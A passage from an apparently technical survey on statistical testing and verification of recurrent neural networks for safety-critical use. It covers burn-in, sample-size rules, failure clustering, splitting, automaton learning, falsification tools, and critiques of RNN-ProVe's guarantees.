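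$$\text{steps} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{\ln(D/\tau)}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

With ε = δ = 10⁻⁹, the running example needs 2.07 × 10¹⁰ tests of 73 steps each, about 1.5 × 10¹² steps in total. At a microsecond per step, that takes 17.5 days on one processor, compared with under six hours for a network without recurrence. The table gives the same calculation for other contraction factors.

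| Contraction factor | Steps per test | Total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 days |
| 0.9 | 73 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 17.5 days |
| 0.99 | 757 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 6 months |
| 0.999 | 7,598 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 years |

The work grows in proportion to the window length, whereas for a grid it grows exponentially. Long tests do take a lot of computing time, but whether they take too much depends on how slowly the network forgets and how long each step takes. Testing the Mamba model with a restricted time step, whose window is about 8,000 inputs, would take about five years. The unrestricted model has a window of more than 10²¹ inputs, so even a single test is infeasible.

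### Burn-in

Every simulation needs a starting state, which is usually chosen arbitrarily. Burn-in is the first part of a run, up to the point where that choice no longer matters. The running example starts at 0 when someone switches it on, but after an hour in service its state reflects a long history. A test that stops too early can miss failures that only such a history produces.

With the earlier limit of 0.83 and independent uniform inputs, every three-step test would pass, however many were run. The share of runs that end above the limit rises from one in 27,000 after four steps to roughly one in 5,000 for long runs. More tests can't correct for a burn-in that is too short, because every test has the same bias.

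The window determines how long the burn-in must be. After 73 shared inputs, two runs of the running example are within 0.001 of each other, whatever their starting states. To allow for the remaining difference, the engineer can test against 0.829 instead of 0.83. If the output after a full history exceeds 0.83, a simulation with the same last 73 inputs exceeds 0.829, so the test can't understate the failure probability.

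Burn-in is also needed in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples by running a long random process. *Metropolis Sampling* (2017) points out that the length required there is generally unknown. For a contracting network, it can be calculated from the weights, but no burn-in is long enough for a latch. Starting each test from a randomly drawn hidden state would remove the need for burn-in, but only if the draws match the states that real histories produce.

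### Failure at the last step or anywhere in the run

A test can check only the last output or every output after the burn-in. Checking the last output measures the probability of a bad output at a random moment, while checking every output measures the probability of at least one bad output during a whole run. In the running example, the output has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of exceeding the limit of 0.83 at a given moment, but about a 1 in 80 chance of exceeding it at least once in a run that continues for 73 steps after the burn-in.

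When a requirement is stated per flight hour, checking every output in a simulated sequence takes much less computing time than checking only the last. At ten runs of the network a second, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour became 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run, which required 7.5 × 10¹⁴ tests. If each test takes 73 steps and checks only the last output, a single processor needs about 1,700 years. If each test instead simulates an entire hour, or 36,000 steps, and fails if any output is bad, the failure probability to rule out is 10⁻⁹ per test. That requires 2.07 × 10¹⁰ tests, which take 24 years. This matches the original calculation for a network with no recurrence, because the burn-in adds only 0.2% to each test.

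Whole-hour tests also address a problem that Zakrzewski left open. If only three or more consecutive bad outputs affect the aircraft, the engineer can count a test as failed only when three occur in a row. The engineer can then measure how often failures cluster instead of assuming that they are independent. But the simulated inputs have to change over the hour as real ones do.

### An LSTM tested on thousands of signals

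Bonassi and colleagues ran this kind of check on the five-cell LSTM they had trained to model acidity in a chemical reactor. The network takes the valve-controlled flow of an alkaline liquid as input and predicts the pH of the mixture. Each time step represents ten seconds. They wanted to find the range its outputs stay within, so that an engineer could compare it with a known safe range.

Each test signal lasted 2,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of plant time. It held one randomly chosen level for 300 to 2,000 seconds, then moved to another. Each entry of the initial hidden state was drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The output was checked at every step, so the test included the initial transient.

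To choose the number of runs, they used the scenario approach, a method for making design decisions under uncertainty. The engineer draws random scenarios and finds the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives the standard guarantee. If the problem is convex and the number of scenarios is at least

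$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right),$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen design fails in at most a share ε of all scenarios. Here $d$ is the number of quantities that the engineer adjusts. More adjustable quantities require more scenarios, because the design can fit the sample too closely. A scenario can be an entire time series. In predictive control, for example, it is a random sequence of disturbances over the planning period, according to *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026).

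In the reactor study, the only adjustable quantity was the radius of a ball around zero that had to contain every output, so $d = 1$. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives

$$N \ge 200\,(13.82 + 1) = 2{,}963.1,$$

or 2,964 runs and about 5.9 million steps. Bonassi and colleagues repeated the calculation for ten input ranges and did the same for the simulated reactor. The LSTM's outputs stayed in almost the same region as the reactor's, a ball with a radius of about 1 in normalized units.

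The calculation needed fewer than half as many runs. The smallest ball that contains all sampled outputs has a radius equal to the largest output seen, and the zero-failure rule already covers that case. It requires

$$\frac{\ln(10^{-6})}{\ln(0.99)} = 1{,}374.6,$$

so 1,375 runs, or 2.75 million steps, would have given the same guarantee. The scenario formula is larger because it is a simple bound meant for any number of adjustable quantities. Others have tightened it. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) has $d-1$ in place of $d$, which reduces the number to 2,764, and a sharper formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives 1,382, only seven more than the zero-failure rule.

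The guarantee is modest. A failure chance of 1% per run means up to one bad run in about 560 hours of plant time. With ε = δ = 10⁻⁹ and the same signals, the zero-failure rule requires about 4 × 10¹³ steps, which would take 16 months at a microsecond per step. Bounding the range also does little to establish accuracy, because a network could predict the wrong pH at every step and still stay inside the ball.

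### One long run in place of many short ones

Zakrzewski suggested that one very long simulation might sometimes replace many independent tests. He had in mind a network inside a feedback loop, where the network's outputs affect its later inputs, but the idea applies equally to a recurrent network. The long run needs only one burn-in, and every later step provides a check.

These checks are not independent. In the running example, two neighbouring outputs share 72 of the 73 inputs in their windows. Statisticians often measure the resulting loss of information by the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well. For a long run of $N$ steps, the formula in *Multi-fidelity Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) comes to approximately

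$$\frac{N}{1 + 2(\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3 + \dots)},$$

where $\rho_s$ is the correlation between outputs $s$ steps apart. If we remove the tanh from the running example and keep the inputs independent, $\rho_s$ is $0.9^s$. The correlations add up to 9, so the denominator is 19. A million steps then estimate the average output about as well as 53,000 independent samples would.

For rare failures, the correlation between outputs is the wrong thing to measure. What matters is whether the failures themselves come in clusters. Suppose each step fails with probability $p$. For rare failures in a long run, the chance of seeing none in $N$ steps is about

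$$e^{-\theta N p},$$

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 called the extremal index. As *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) explains, $1/\theta$ is the average number of failures in a cluster when θ is above zero. The zero-failure rule becomes

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\theta\,\varepsilon}.$$

If failures come in clusters of ten, the run has to be ten times longer than if they came one at a time. This scaling holds because separate clusters are almost independent when failures are rare. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) attributes this independence result to Hsing.

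Outputs can depend on one another without their extremes clustering. According to *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), θ is 1 for normally distributed sequences whose correlations fall fast enough. Without the tanh, the running example produces such a sequence if its inputs are normal. With the tanh and uniform inputs, an output above 0.83 is followed by another about 6% of the time, and the average cluster has fewer than 1.1 failures. A limit closer to the maximum of 0.853 produces even less clustering. One run of about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ steps could therefore replace 1.5 × 10¹² steps of separate tests, reducing the running time from 17.5 days to about six hours.

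To claim this saving, the engineer has to know how failures cluster, and can't learn that from a run without failures. Because the network is contracting, outputs 73 steps apart depend on separate inputs, up to the small tolerance, so they are independent if the inputs are. The engineer can therefore cautiously count a run of $N$ steps as at least $N/73$ independent tests, however badly failures cluster. With that count, testing again takes 17.5 days, the same as for separate runs.

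A more general bound appears in *Missing Mass Concentration for Markov Chains* (2020). A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, and a recurrent network with independent inputs is an example. Let $T$ be the longest average time, from any starting state, to reach a set that the chain occupies at least half the time. For long runs, the chance of missing a failure set of probability ε for $t$ steps is then at most roughly

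$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,t}{e\,T}\right).$$

If $T$ were ten steps, the run would need about 27 steps to replace each independent test, so meeting the target above would take 6.5 days.

A long run is much less informative when its inputs change slowly. In the reactor study, each input level lasted 115 steps on average, so a 2,000-step signal contained only about 17 levels. If one level causes a bad output, the output probably stays bad until the level changes. Treating the 2,000 outputs as independent tests would exaggerate the evidence about a hundredfold.

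The zero-failure rule fails for a latch. Suppose the latch's inputs are random but never larger than 0.5 in magnitude, and the property is that its output never exceeds 0.9. About half of all runs settle on the positive side and soon violate the property. The others settle on the negative side and stay there forever, so they never violate it. A single run of 20 billion steps therefore has about a 50% chance of passing, and making it longer does not help. Ten short runs from the starting state would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault.

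Rare switching causes a milder version of the same problem. *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains* (2012) gives the example of a two-state process that occasionally jumps between states. If it jumps once in a million steps on average, a run of a million steps has a 37% chance of never leaving its first state.

### Sharing the work between processors

Independent runs are easy to divide among processors. Runs that take 17.5 days on one processor would take 24 seconds on the 64,000 that Zakrzewski mentions. Whether the sixth premise holds therefore depends heavily on the available hardware.

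A long run can also be cut into pieces, but each piece needs its own burn-in. If the burn-in takes $b$ steps and the useful part $n$, one processor needs $b + n$ steps, while $P$ processors need $b + n/P$ each. *Scalable Inference for Markov Processes with Intractable Likelihoods* (2014) identifies this repeated burn-in as a limit on the gain from parallel runs. The limit hardly matters in the running example, where each of 64,000 processors would run about 324,000 useful steps after a burn-in of 73. At the other extreme, each run supplies only one useful step. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) describes this approach for graphics processors, which can run thousands of chains at once. A thousand chains with one sample each give an effective sample size of a thousand, without the need to work out how strongly neighbouring steps depend on one another.

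Parallel runs also need independent random inputs. Zakrzewski proposed that one processor generate all the test points and the others evaluate them. For a recurrent network, this creates a bottleneck because every test uses 73 random numbers. In the running example, one generator would have to supply 64 billion numbers a second to keep 64,000 processors busy. Giving each processor its own part of a very long pseudorandom sequence avoids the bottleneck.

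#### Processing the steps of one run in parallel

A tanh network has to process its steps in order, because each update needs the result of the last one. State-space models don't have this limitation. If $h_1 = a_1h_0 + u_1$ and $h_2 = a_2h_1 + u_2$, then

$$h_2 = (a_2a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2u_1 + u_2).$$

The two steps combine into one step of the same form. Because the coefficients depend only on the inputs, one computer can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4. They then merge the results, and so on. This is called a parallel scan. It reduces 2,000 steps to 11 rounds, since each round halves the number of pieces. A model with several layers needs one scan per layer, because each layer's coefficients depend on the outputs of the layer below.

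The scan reduces the waiting time but not the amount of arithmetic, so it helps most with a single long run or when there are more processors than runs. With billions of separate tests, the processors are already busy, and a scan would save little time.

### Steering runs towards rare failures

Plain sampling spends nearly all its time on histories that are far from failure. Splitting, which physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how much radiation passes through a shield, concentrates on histories that are closer to failing. The engineer runs many histories for a short time, keeps those that have come closest to failing, and copies each one several times. The copies continue with different random inputs, and the process repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives an estimate of the failure probability.

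In the running example, about one random five-step history in two billion takes the output above 0.85. Working backwards through the update shows that, in such a history, the output must be above 0.34 after the first step, 0.67 after the second, 0.80 after the third and 0.84 after the fourth. Suppose the engineer runs 100,000 histories at each step, discards those below that step's threshold and copies the rest to bring the number back to 100,000. About 14% pass the first threshold and less than 1% pass the fourth, but the last step still produces several dozen failures on average. The whole search takes 500,000 steps, whereas plain sampling would need about ten billion to find a single failure.

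This example suits splitting because a high output at one step makes a high output at the next more likely, and because the thresholds come from the weights. Many faults have no such early signs. For example, if a unit stays at zero until a particular combination of inputs arrives, there is no basis for choosing which simulations to continue, so splitting does no better than plain sampling.

A splitting run that finds no failures is also harder to interpret, because the zero-failure rule assumes independent tests and copies of the same history share their early inputs. If the early selection discards the histories that lead to a fault, running more copies in the later stages won't reveal it. Splitting is therefore better for finding failures or estimating how often they occur than for replacing the number of independent tests that the zero-failure rule requires.

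### Sampling checks on networks that read symbols

Researchers have also used random sampling on recurrent networks that process text, system logs and DNA. Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, modeled a network as a set of states with labelled transitions between them. They distinguished properties of individual states from temporal properties, which describe the network's behavior over time. They tested two models that predict the next character of a text and found that neither satisfied the properties often enough to be considered safe.

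Vengertsev and Sherman found that sampling was more efficient than exploring the entire state space. Properties of individual states usually required sampling only a small fraction of the model, but temporal properties required up to 20% of its computations. That percentage does not necessarily apply to large networks, where testing a fifth of all inputs would be impossible. The zero-failure rule requires the same number of tests however many possible histories there are, so the required percentage should fall as the number of histories grows.

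*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines sampling with bound propagation. Its tool can check whether every admissible input sequence up to a given length satisfies a property, or calculate what share of them do. It tracks the possible values through the network as polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces, and simplifies any that acquire too many corners. It calculates the share by sampling points from these sets.

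Simplifying a set by enlarging it can make sampling useless. For example, if the exact set is a line segment and the tool encloses it in a rectangle, a random point in the rectangle almost never lies on the segment. Liang and colleagues therefore require every simplified set to have the same dimension as the original.

#### Learning a description of the failures

Most sampling checks return only a pass or a list of failures. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) introduced a method that also looks for a pattern in the failures. Without access to the weights, it tries to learn a finite automaton that accepts exactly those sequences on which the network violates the property.

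The learner runs the network on chosen sequences and records which ones are violations. It builds an automaton from these results and compares it with the network on a random sample of sequences. If they disagree on any sequence, the learner uses it to improve the automaton and repeats the comparison. A recurrent network can be too complicated for any finite automaton to match, so the method limits the size of the automaton and the length of the sequences.

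If the final automaton accepts nothing and agrees with the network on the whole sample, the probability of a violation is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. If the automaton accepts anything, the network certainly violates the property, because the learner has found a real violation.

Repeated attempts could weaken the guarantee, as they do when an engineer keeps retraining and retesting a network. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prevent this by enlarging the sample at each attempt. At attempt $i$, they use

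$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

sequences. This keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a bad automaton at that attempt below $\delta/2^i$, and these chances add up to less than δ over any number of attempts. The extra cost is small. With ε = δ = 0.01, the second attempt takes 600 sequences, compared with 459 for a single use of the zero-failure rule.

One of their networks classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or anomalous, with errors on only 2.65% of 33,600 test logs. The researchers checked whether it always flagged logs containing message types that never occurred in the normal training logs. It did not, and the method found a first violation within a few seconds on average. The learned automaton showed that the network could accept such a message among the first two entries of a log, which gives an engineer a better idea of where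 to look than a single failed test would.

Learning an automaton of the whole network and then checking the property on it worked less well than the direct method. For a network that imitated a car's cruise control, several extracted automata violated a rule about braking, but the network itself rejected every counterexample. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million more sequences for each of these automata and found no real violation. The direct method also reported no violations, and took less than a second.

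Their largest check was of a network that recognizes a pattern called a TATA-box in DNA sequences of 50 letters. Attempts to extract an automaton of the whole network timed out, but the direct method finished and found no violations. With ε = δ = 10⁻⁴, it sampled 105,967 sequences in an average of 868 seconds. Each sequence took about 8 milliseconds, roughly 8,000 times as long as the microsecond per test in Zakrzewski's estimates. At this speed, the 20.7 billion tests for ε = δ = 10⁻⁹ would take more than five years on the same computer, even though each sequence has only 50 steps.

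## Which input histories the tests draw

Every failure probability depends on a distribution of input histories. Zakrzewski concedes that the estimates "would be meaningless" without an assumed distribution, but argues that all statistical reliability calculations for aircraft certification need a similar one. For a recurrent network, the assumption has to cover how inputs follow one another as well as how often each value occurs.

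### The same network under different inputs

In the running example, five inputs of 1 take the output to 0.851, so the property "the output never exceeds 0.85" is false. Suppose an engineer tests this property with independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1, and checks the output at the end of each run. For that output to exceed 0.85, the sum inside the last tanh must exceed 1.256. The previous state is never above 0.853, so it contributes at most 0.768, and the last input must be above 0.976 to make up the rest. Working back through the earlier steps, as in the splitting example, gives five conditions that every violating run must meet.

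| Input | State needed after it | Input must exceed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.850 | 0.976 | 1.18% |
| Second to last | 0.840 | 0.908 | 4.62% |
| Third to last | 0.802 | 0.672 | 16.4% |
| Fourth to last | 0.671 | 0.090 | 45.5% |
| Fifth to last | 0.348 | −0.810 | 90.5% |

Because the inputs are independent, the chance of meeting all five conditions is the product

$$0.0118 \times 0.0462 \times 0.164 \times 0.455 \times 0.905 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

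The chance that a run ends in a violation is therefore below $4 \times 10^{-5}$, however long the run is, and 1,000 runs all pass with a probability of at least

$$(1 - 4 \times 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 0.96.$$

The real chance of missing the fault is even higher, because each condition assumes that the rest of the history favours a violation as much as possible.

If the engineer instead draws one level uniformly between −1 and 1 and holds it for the whole run, each input taken alone has the same distribution as before. But the output settles above 0.85 whenever the level is above 0.982, which happens in about one run in 113. The probability that a thousand such runs would all miss the fault is about 1 in 7,000.

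If the real signal never goes above 0.98, the output never reaches 0.85 and the failure probability is zero. An adversary who chooses the inputs can cause a failure in a single run by setting the input to 1 at every step.

### Correlated inputs and feedback

For a network without memory, an engineer can record the readings that occur in service and sample from them. Zakrzewski's default is a uniform distribution, which uses no information about which conditions are common. He recommends replacing it with one that matches how often the aircraft is in each operating regime.

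Recordings are much less useful for sequences. A sensor read ten times a second produces about 300 million readings a year, but these cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories in the running example's 73-input window. The engineer therefore needs a model of how the signal changes from one reading to the next.

In a feedback loop, a tester can't write down the inputs in advance because they depend on the network's earlier outputs. Zakrzewski proposes specifying the probabilities of transitions between input vectors, instead of the probabilities of the vectors themselves, and simulating the whole loop. At each step, such a simulation draws random disturbances, calculates the next sensor readings from the physical state, runs the network once and uses its output to update the physical state. The resulting input histories have the correlations that the simulated system produces.

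Feedback can also cancel out a network's forgetting. Suppose that half of each input in the running example comes from the previous output and half from a disturbance $w_t$ between −1 and 1:

$$x_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,w_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_t = \tanh(1.15\,h_{t-1} + 0.25\,w_t).$$

The weight on the old state has risen from 0.9 to 1.15, which turns the loop into a latch. If the first disturbance is 1 or −1 and no later one is larger than 0.1 in size, the state keeps the sign of the first disturbance forever. Two copies of the network still converge when they receive the same inputs, but in a loop, copies in different states receive different inputs. A burn-in calculated from the network's weights alone is therefore not valid here. The engineer has to show that the effect of old disturbances fades in the network and the physical system together.

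#### A distribution built from accident sequences

A study for the American nuclear regulator shows how much work it takes to build a realistic distribution of input histories. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested a digital control system at Idaho National Laboratory. The system is conventional software, not a neural network. One of its functions is to send a shutdown signal when conditions in an experimental cooling loop of a test reactor become abnormal.

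Chu and colleagues started from the reactor's risk assessment, which lists combinations of component failures and the frequency of each. From the top 200 combinations, they drew 10,000 cases in proportion to frequency. They then drew the details of each failure at random, such as how long a valve takes to close (between 15 and 45 seconds). A simulation of the loop turned each case into a history of pressures, temperatures and flows, and a computer fed these histories to the control system. They attributed 61 early or late signals to inaccurate input and output modules, and so counted no failures. With a uniform prior, zero failures in 10,000 cases gives an average failure probability of about 10⁻⁴.

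That figure depends on several simplifications. Chu and colleagues assumed uniform distributions for the failure details and started every case at full power. Their simulation also simplified some controls that the tested system itself performs. Because the histories were complete before testing began, the system's outputs could not affect its later inputs. This matters little for a system that sends one shutdown signal, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of a controller. Chu and colleagues also used dummy values for inputs that the shutdown function did not need, and they warn that this may have affected the system's internal state. Dummy values would be riskier in a recurrent network, where every input can change the hidden state.

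### Searching for failures instead of sampling

When failures are rare, engineers often search for them by using the result of each simulation to choose the next input, a method called falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools and uniform random sampling on simulated control systems. Each method had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

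One requirement is that a car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random throttle and brake signals never violated it, but GLLMPro, a tool that prompts a language model to propose inputs, found a violation in the first simulation of every trial. Its prompts included the signal names, so the model could presumably infer that full throttle with no braking, the car's equivalent of five inputs of 1, would violate the requirement.

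The rules for the input signals also affect the results, even for random sampling. Another requirement is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in only one of ten trials when the teams could choose the shape of the signals, but in all ten, after about 20 simulations on average, when the signals had to stay constant between fixed change points.

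Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, describe a search for loops that contain recurrent networks. It simulates the loop and finds the moment at which the system comes closest to breaking the requirement. It then works backwards, using linear approximations of the loop along that run, to calculate how a small change in the input at each earlier time would affect the system at that moment. It shifts the whole input signal in the most damaging direction and repeats. The search can get stuck, so they combine it with random restarts or another global search. In their case study, the method found violations every time black-box testing failed to.

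A search that finds nothing proves very little, because it provides no ε and δ. The 2026 competition included Yaghoubi and Fainekos's benchmark of a steam condenser with a recurrent controller. No tool found a violation, so the controller may be safe or its violations may be hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that the second explanation can't be dismissed. It trained 26 networks to contain known violations and counted only the violations that several strong attacks had all missed. Twenty-two of the networks had at least seven of these hidden violations.

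One competition tool, Part-X, also estimates the share of the input space that violates a requirement. For the condenser, under the stricter input rules, it put the upper bound on this share at 0.0027% with 95% confidence. Such bounds should be read with caution. For a requirement that five cars keep a minimum distance, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero, although it had found real violations in all ten trials.

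### Drawing hidden states directly

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method for checking agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. RNN-ProVe avoids long simulations by drawing hidden states at random and running the network for a single step from each. In the main test, an agent crosses a grid and sees only the neighbouring cells. RNN-ProVe estimates the share of hidden states possible at a given position that would make the agent choose a move leading to a collision.

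Most randomly drawn hidden states are not feasible, meaning that no real input history can produce them. In the running example, 7.5% of uniform draws between −1 and 1 are above 0.85, but the network can never get past 0.853. If we discard the impossible states, the share falls to 0.19%. RNN-ProVe filters the draws in a similar way, with a classifier:

1. While the agent is training and exploring, record its hidden state at each position it visits.
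2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is feasible at a given position. Keep 20% of the data for testing the classifier.
3. For the position of interest, draw random hidden states from the whole domain, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a bad action.

The table gives the average share of violations over ten trained agents, with a million draws for each sampling method. The baseline calculates the share without sampling, using linear bounds adapted from POPQORN.

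| Grid | Hidden units | Unfiltered sampling | Baseline | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% (223 seconds) | 1.42% (0.03 seconds) |
| 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% (1,051 seconds) | 13.37% (0.02 seconds) |
| 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | no result after 45 minutes | 0.79% (0.02 seconds) |

Without the filter, the estimate for the smallest grid is about 17 times too high. In another task, two agents must push a box together, and each must choose the push action when it is in position. RNN-ProVe reports the share for the worse of the two agents, which was 1.18% on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid.

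The agreement with the baseline is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the 4×4 figure of 1.44% uses exact knowledge of which hidden states are feasible. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline filters hidden states with RNN-ProVe's own classifier, so the comparison tests the sampling but not the filter.

#### Why the exact share is hard to compute

Marzari and Marchesini prove that calculating the share exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the variable assignments that make a logical formula true. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which is already NP-complete.

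Earlier work had shown how to turn a formula into a feedforward network whose output is positive exactly when the input represents a solution. The number of solutions can then be calculated from the volume of inputs with a positive output. Marzari and Marchesini consider a single step of a recurrent network, fix the observation and treat the hidden state as the input. Calculating the volume of bad hidden states is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions.

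The proof uses only one time step and treats every hidden state as feasible, so the difficulty does not come from long histories. The proof is also about computing exact volumes in the worst case, so a deterministic method may still be able to bound the volume for a particular network or prove that it is zero. Marzari and Marchesini write that sound verification would, in principle, require enumerating all reachable hidden states, but the running example's invariant gives a sound proof without enumerating any.

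#### The sample-size theorem

RNN-ProVe's guarantee divides the permitted error ε into three parts: the classifier's error rate $\hat e$ on held-out data, an allowance $\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}$ for the uncertainty in that rate, and an allowance $\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}$ for sampling error. (Here ε is the permitted error in the estimated share, not a failure probability to rule out.) It also divides δ into two parts. The theorem requires

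$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{clf}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{ver}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of held-out examples and $N$ the number of accepted hidden states. For a total error of 5% with 99.9% confidence and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, the two allowances can be 2% each. This takes about 10,400 examples of each kind. The numbers grow with the inverse square of the allowances, as in the Chernoff bound, so estimating a failure rate near one in a million would take trillions. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method does not suit very rare failures.

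A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the theorem covers the volume of feasible bad states as a share of the whole hidden-state domain, but RNN-ProVe calculates the share of accepted states that are bad. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the draws and 13.37% of those were bad, so the bad accepted states made up 1.5% of the whole domain. The two shares differ by about 12 percentage points, while the stated error is at most 1.05 points.

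We could drop the theorem's definition and treat the result as a share of feasible states, which is more useful, but the classifier's mistakes would then matter more. If the classifier is wrong about a fraction $e$ of all draws and accepts a fraction $a$, its mistakes can shift the result by up to $e/a$. On the 16×16 grid, the held-out error was 1.64% and the classifier accepted 12.7% of the draws, so the shift could be up to 13 percentage points, compared with a stated total error of 2.61 and an estimate of 0.79%.

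Even this calculation assumes, without good reason, that the classifier is as accurate on the random draws as on the held-out data. The held-out examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, whereas the draws come from the entire domain, including regions unlike anything in the dataset. The error rate on the held-out data therefore does not bound the error rate on the draws.

In these tasks, the mismatch is unavoidable if we take feasibility literally. Observations and actions are discrete, so the possible histories can be listed one by one, and the hidden states they produce have zero total volume. A random point in a continuous domain almost never matches one of these states exactly, yet the classifier accepts more than a tenth of the points. It must be accepting points near feasible states, which may be a sensible approximation, but the held-out test doesn't measure how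 close those points need to be.

The filter also depends on exploration during training. If the agent never tried a certain kind of history, the classifier may reject the hidden states that such a history produces, and the estimate then leaves out any failures among them. On the 4×4 grid, replacing exact feasibility with the classifier changed the baseline only from 1.44% to 1.43%, which is reassuring. No such check exists for the larger grids, where exploration is harder. If the records include earlier stages of training, some of the hidden states come from weights that the finished agent no longer has.

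RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to equal volumes of hidden states, so even with a perfect filter, the share of feasible states it measures would not be the probability of failure in service. That probability depends on how the inputs are distributed. In the running example, 0.19% of feasible states are above 0.85, but fewer than 0.004% of runs end there with independent uniform inputs, and about 0.9% do with a constant random level. An alternative is to simulate whole episodes with the finished agent and collect the hidden states that occur. These states are feasible by construction and appear as often as they occur in the simulated environment, but each one takes a full run to produce.

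### Worst cases that never happen

Marzari and Marchesini also argue more broadly against deterministic bounding methods, because the sets these methods compute can include hidden states that no real history produces. A reported violation may therefore be impossible in practice. The same problem occurs with feedforward networks. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that when a verifier searches all possible images for a digit that the network classifies with low confidence, the counterexamples are often random noise.

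Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, restrict the proof to typical inputs. They train a flow, an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into an approximation of the data distribution. The engineer chooses a probability, such as 99%, and the flow identifies the densest region that contains that share of the distribution. In the simple distribution, this region is a ball around zero, which a verifier can describe with linear constraints. The verifier checks every point in the region, so the proof is deterministic within it. But the proof does not cover inputs outside the region, and the flow may approximate the data distribution poorly. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), similar methods for testing find more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee.

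If a deterministic check covers impossible input histories as well as all the real ones, a network that passes still has the property for every real history, but a good network may fail because of an impossible one. Random testing can make the more dangerous error of passing a network that violates the property, because its distribution may leave out histories that do occur.

Testers can also easily be wrong about which histories never occur. A sensor that sticks at its upper limit produces five inputs of 1 in a row, which would be extremely unlikely if the inputs were independent. If this happened in one five-step run in a million, the failure probability would be about 2,000 times the one in two billion that independent inputs give.

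A deterministic check can exclude impossible histories if the engineer includes the physical system in it. In the feedback loop above, an input of 1 at every step would take the output past 0.85, but the loop can't produce those inputs. If the state is within ±0.84, the next state is at most

$$\tanh(1.15 \cdot 0.84 + 0.25) \approx 0.838,$$

so the interval is an invariant and the output never exceeds 0.84, whatever the disturbances do. This proof is only as good as the model of the loop. A random test of the same loop would need that model too, as well as a distribution for the disturbances.
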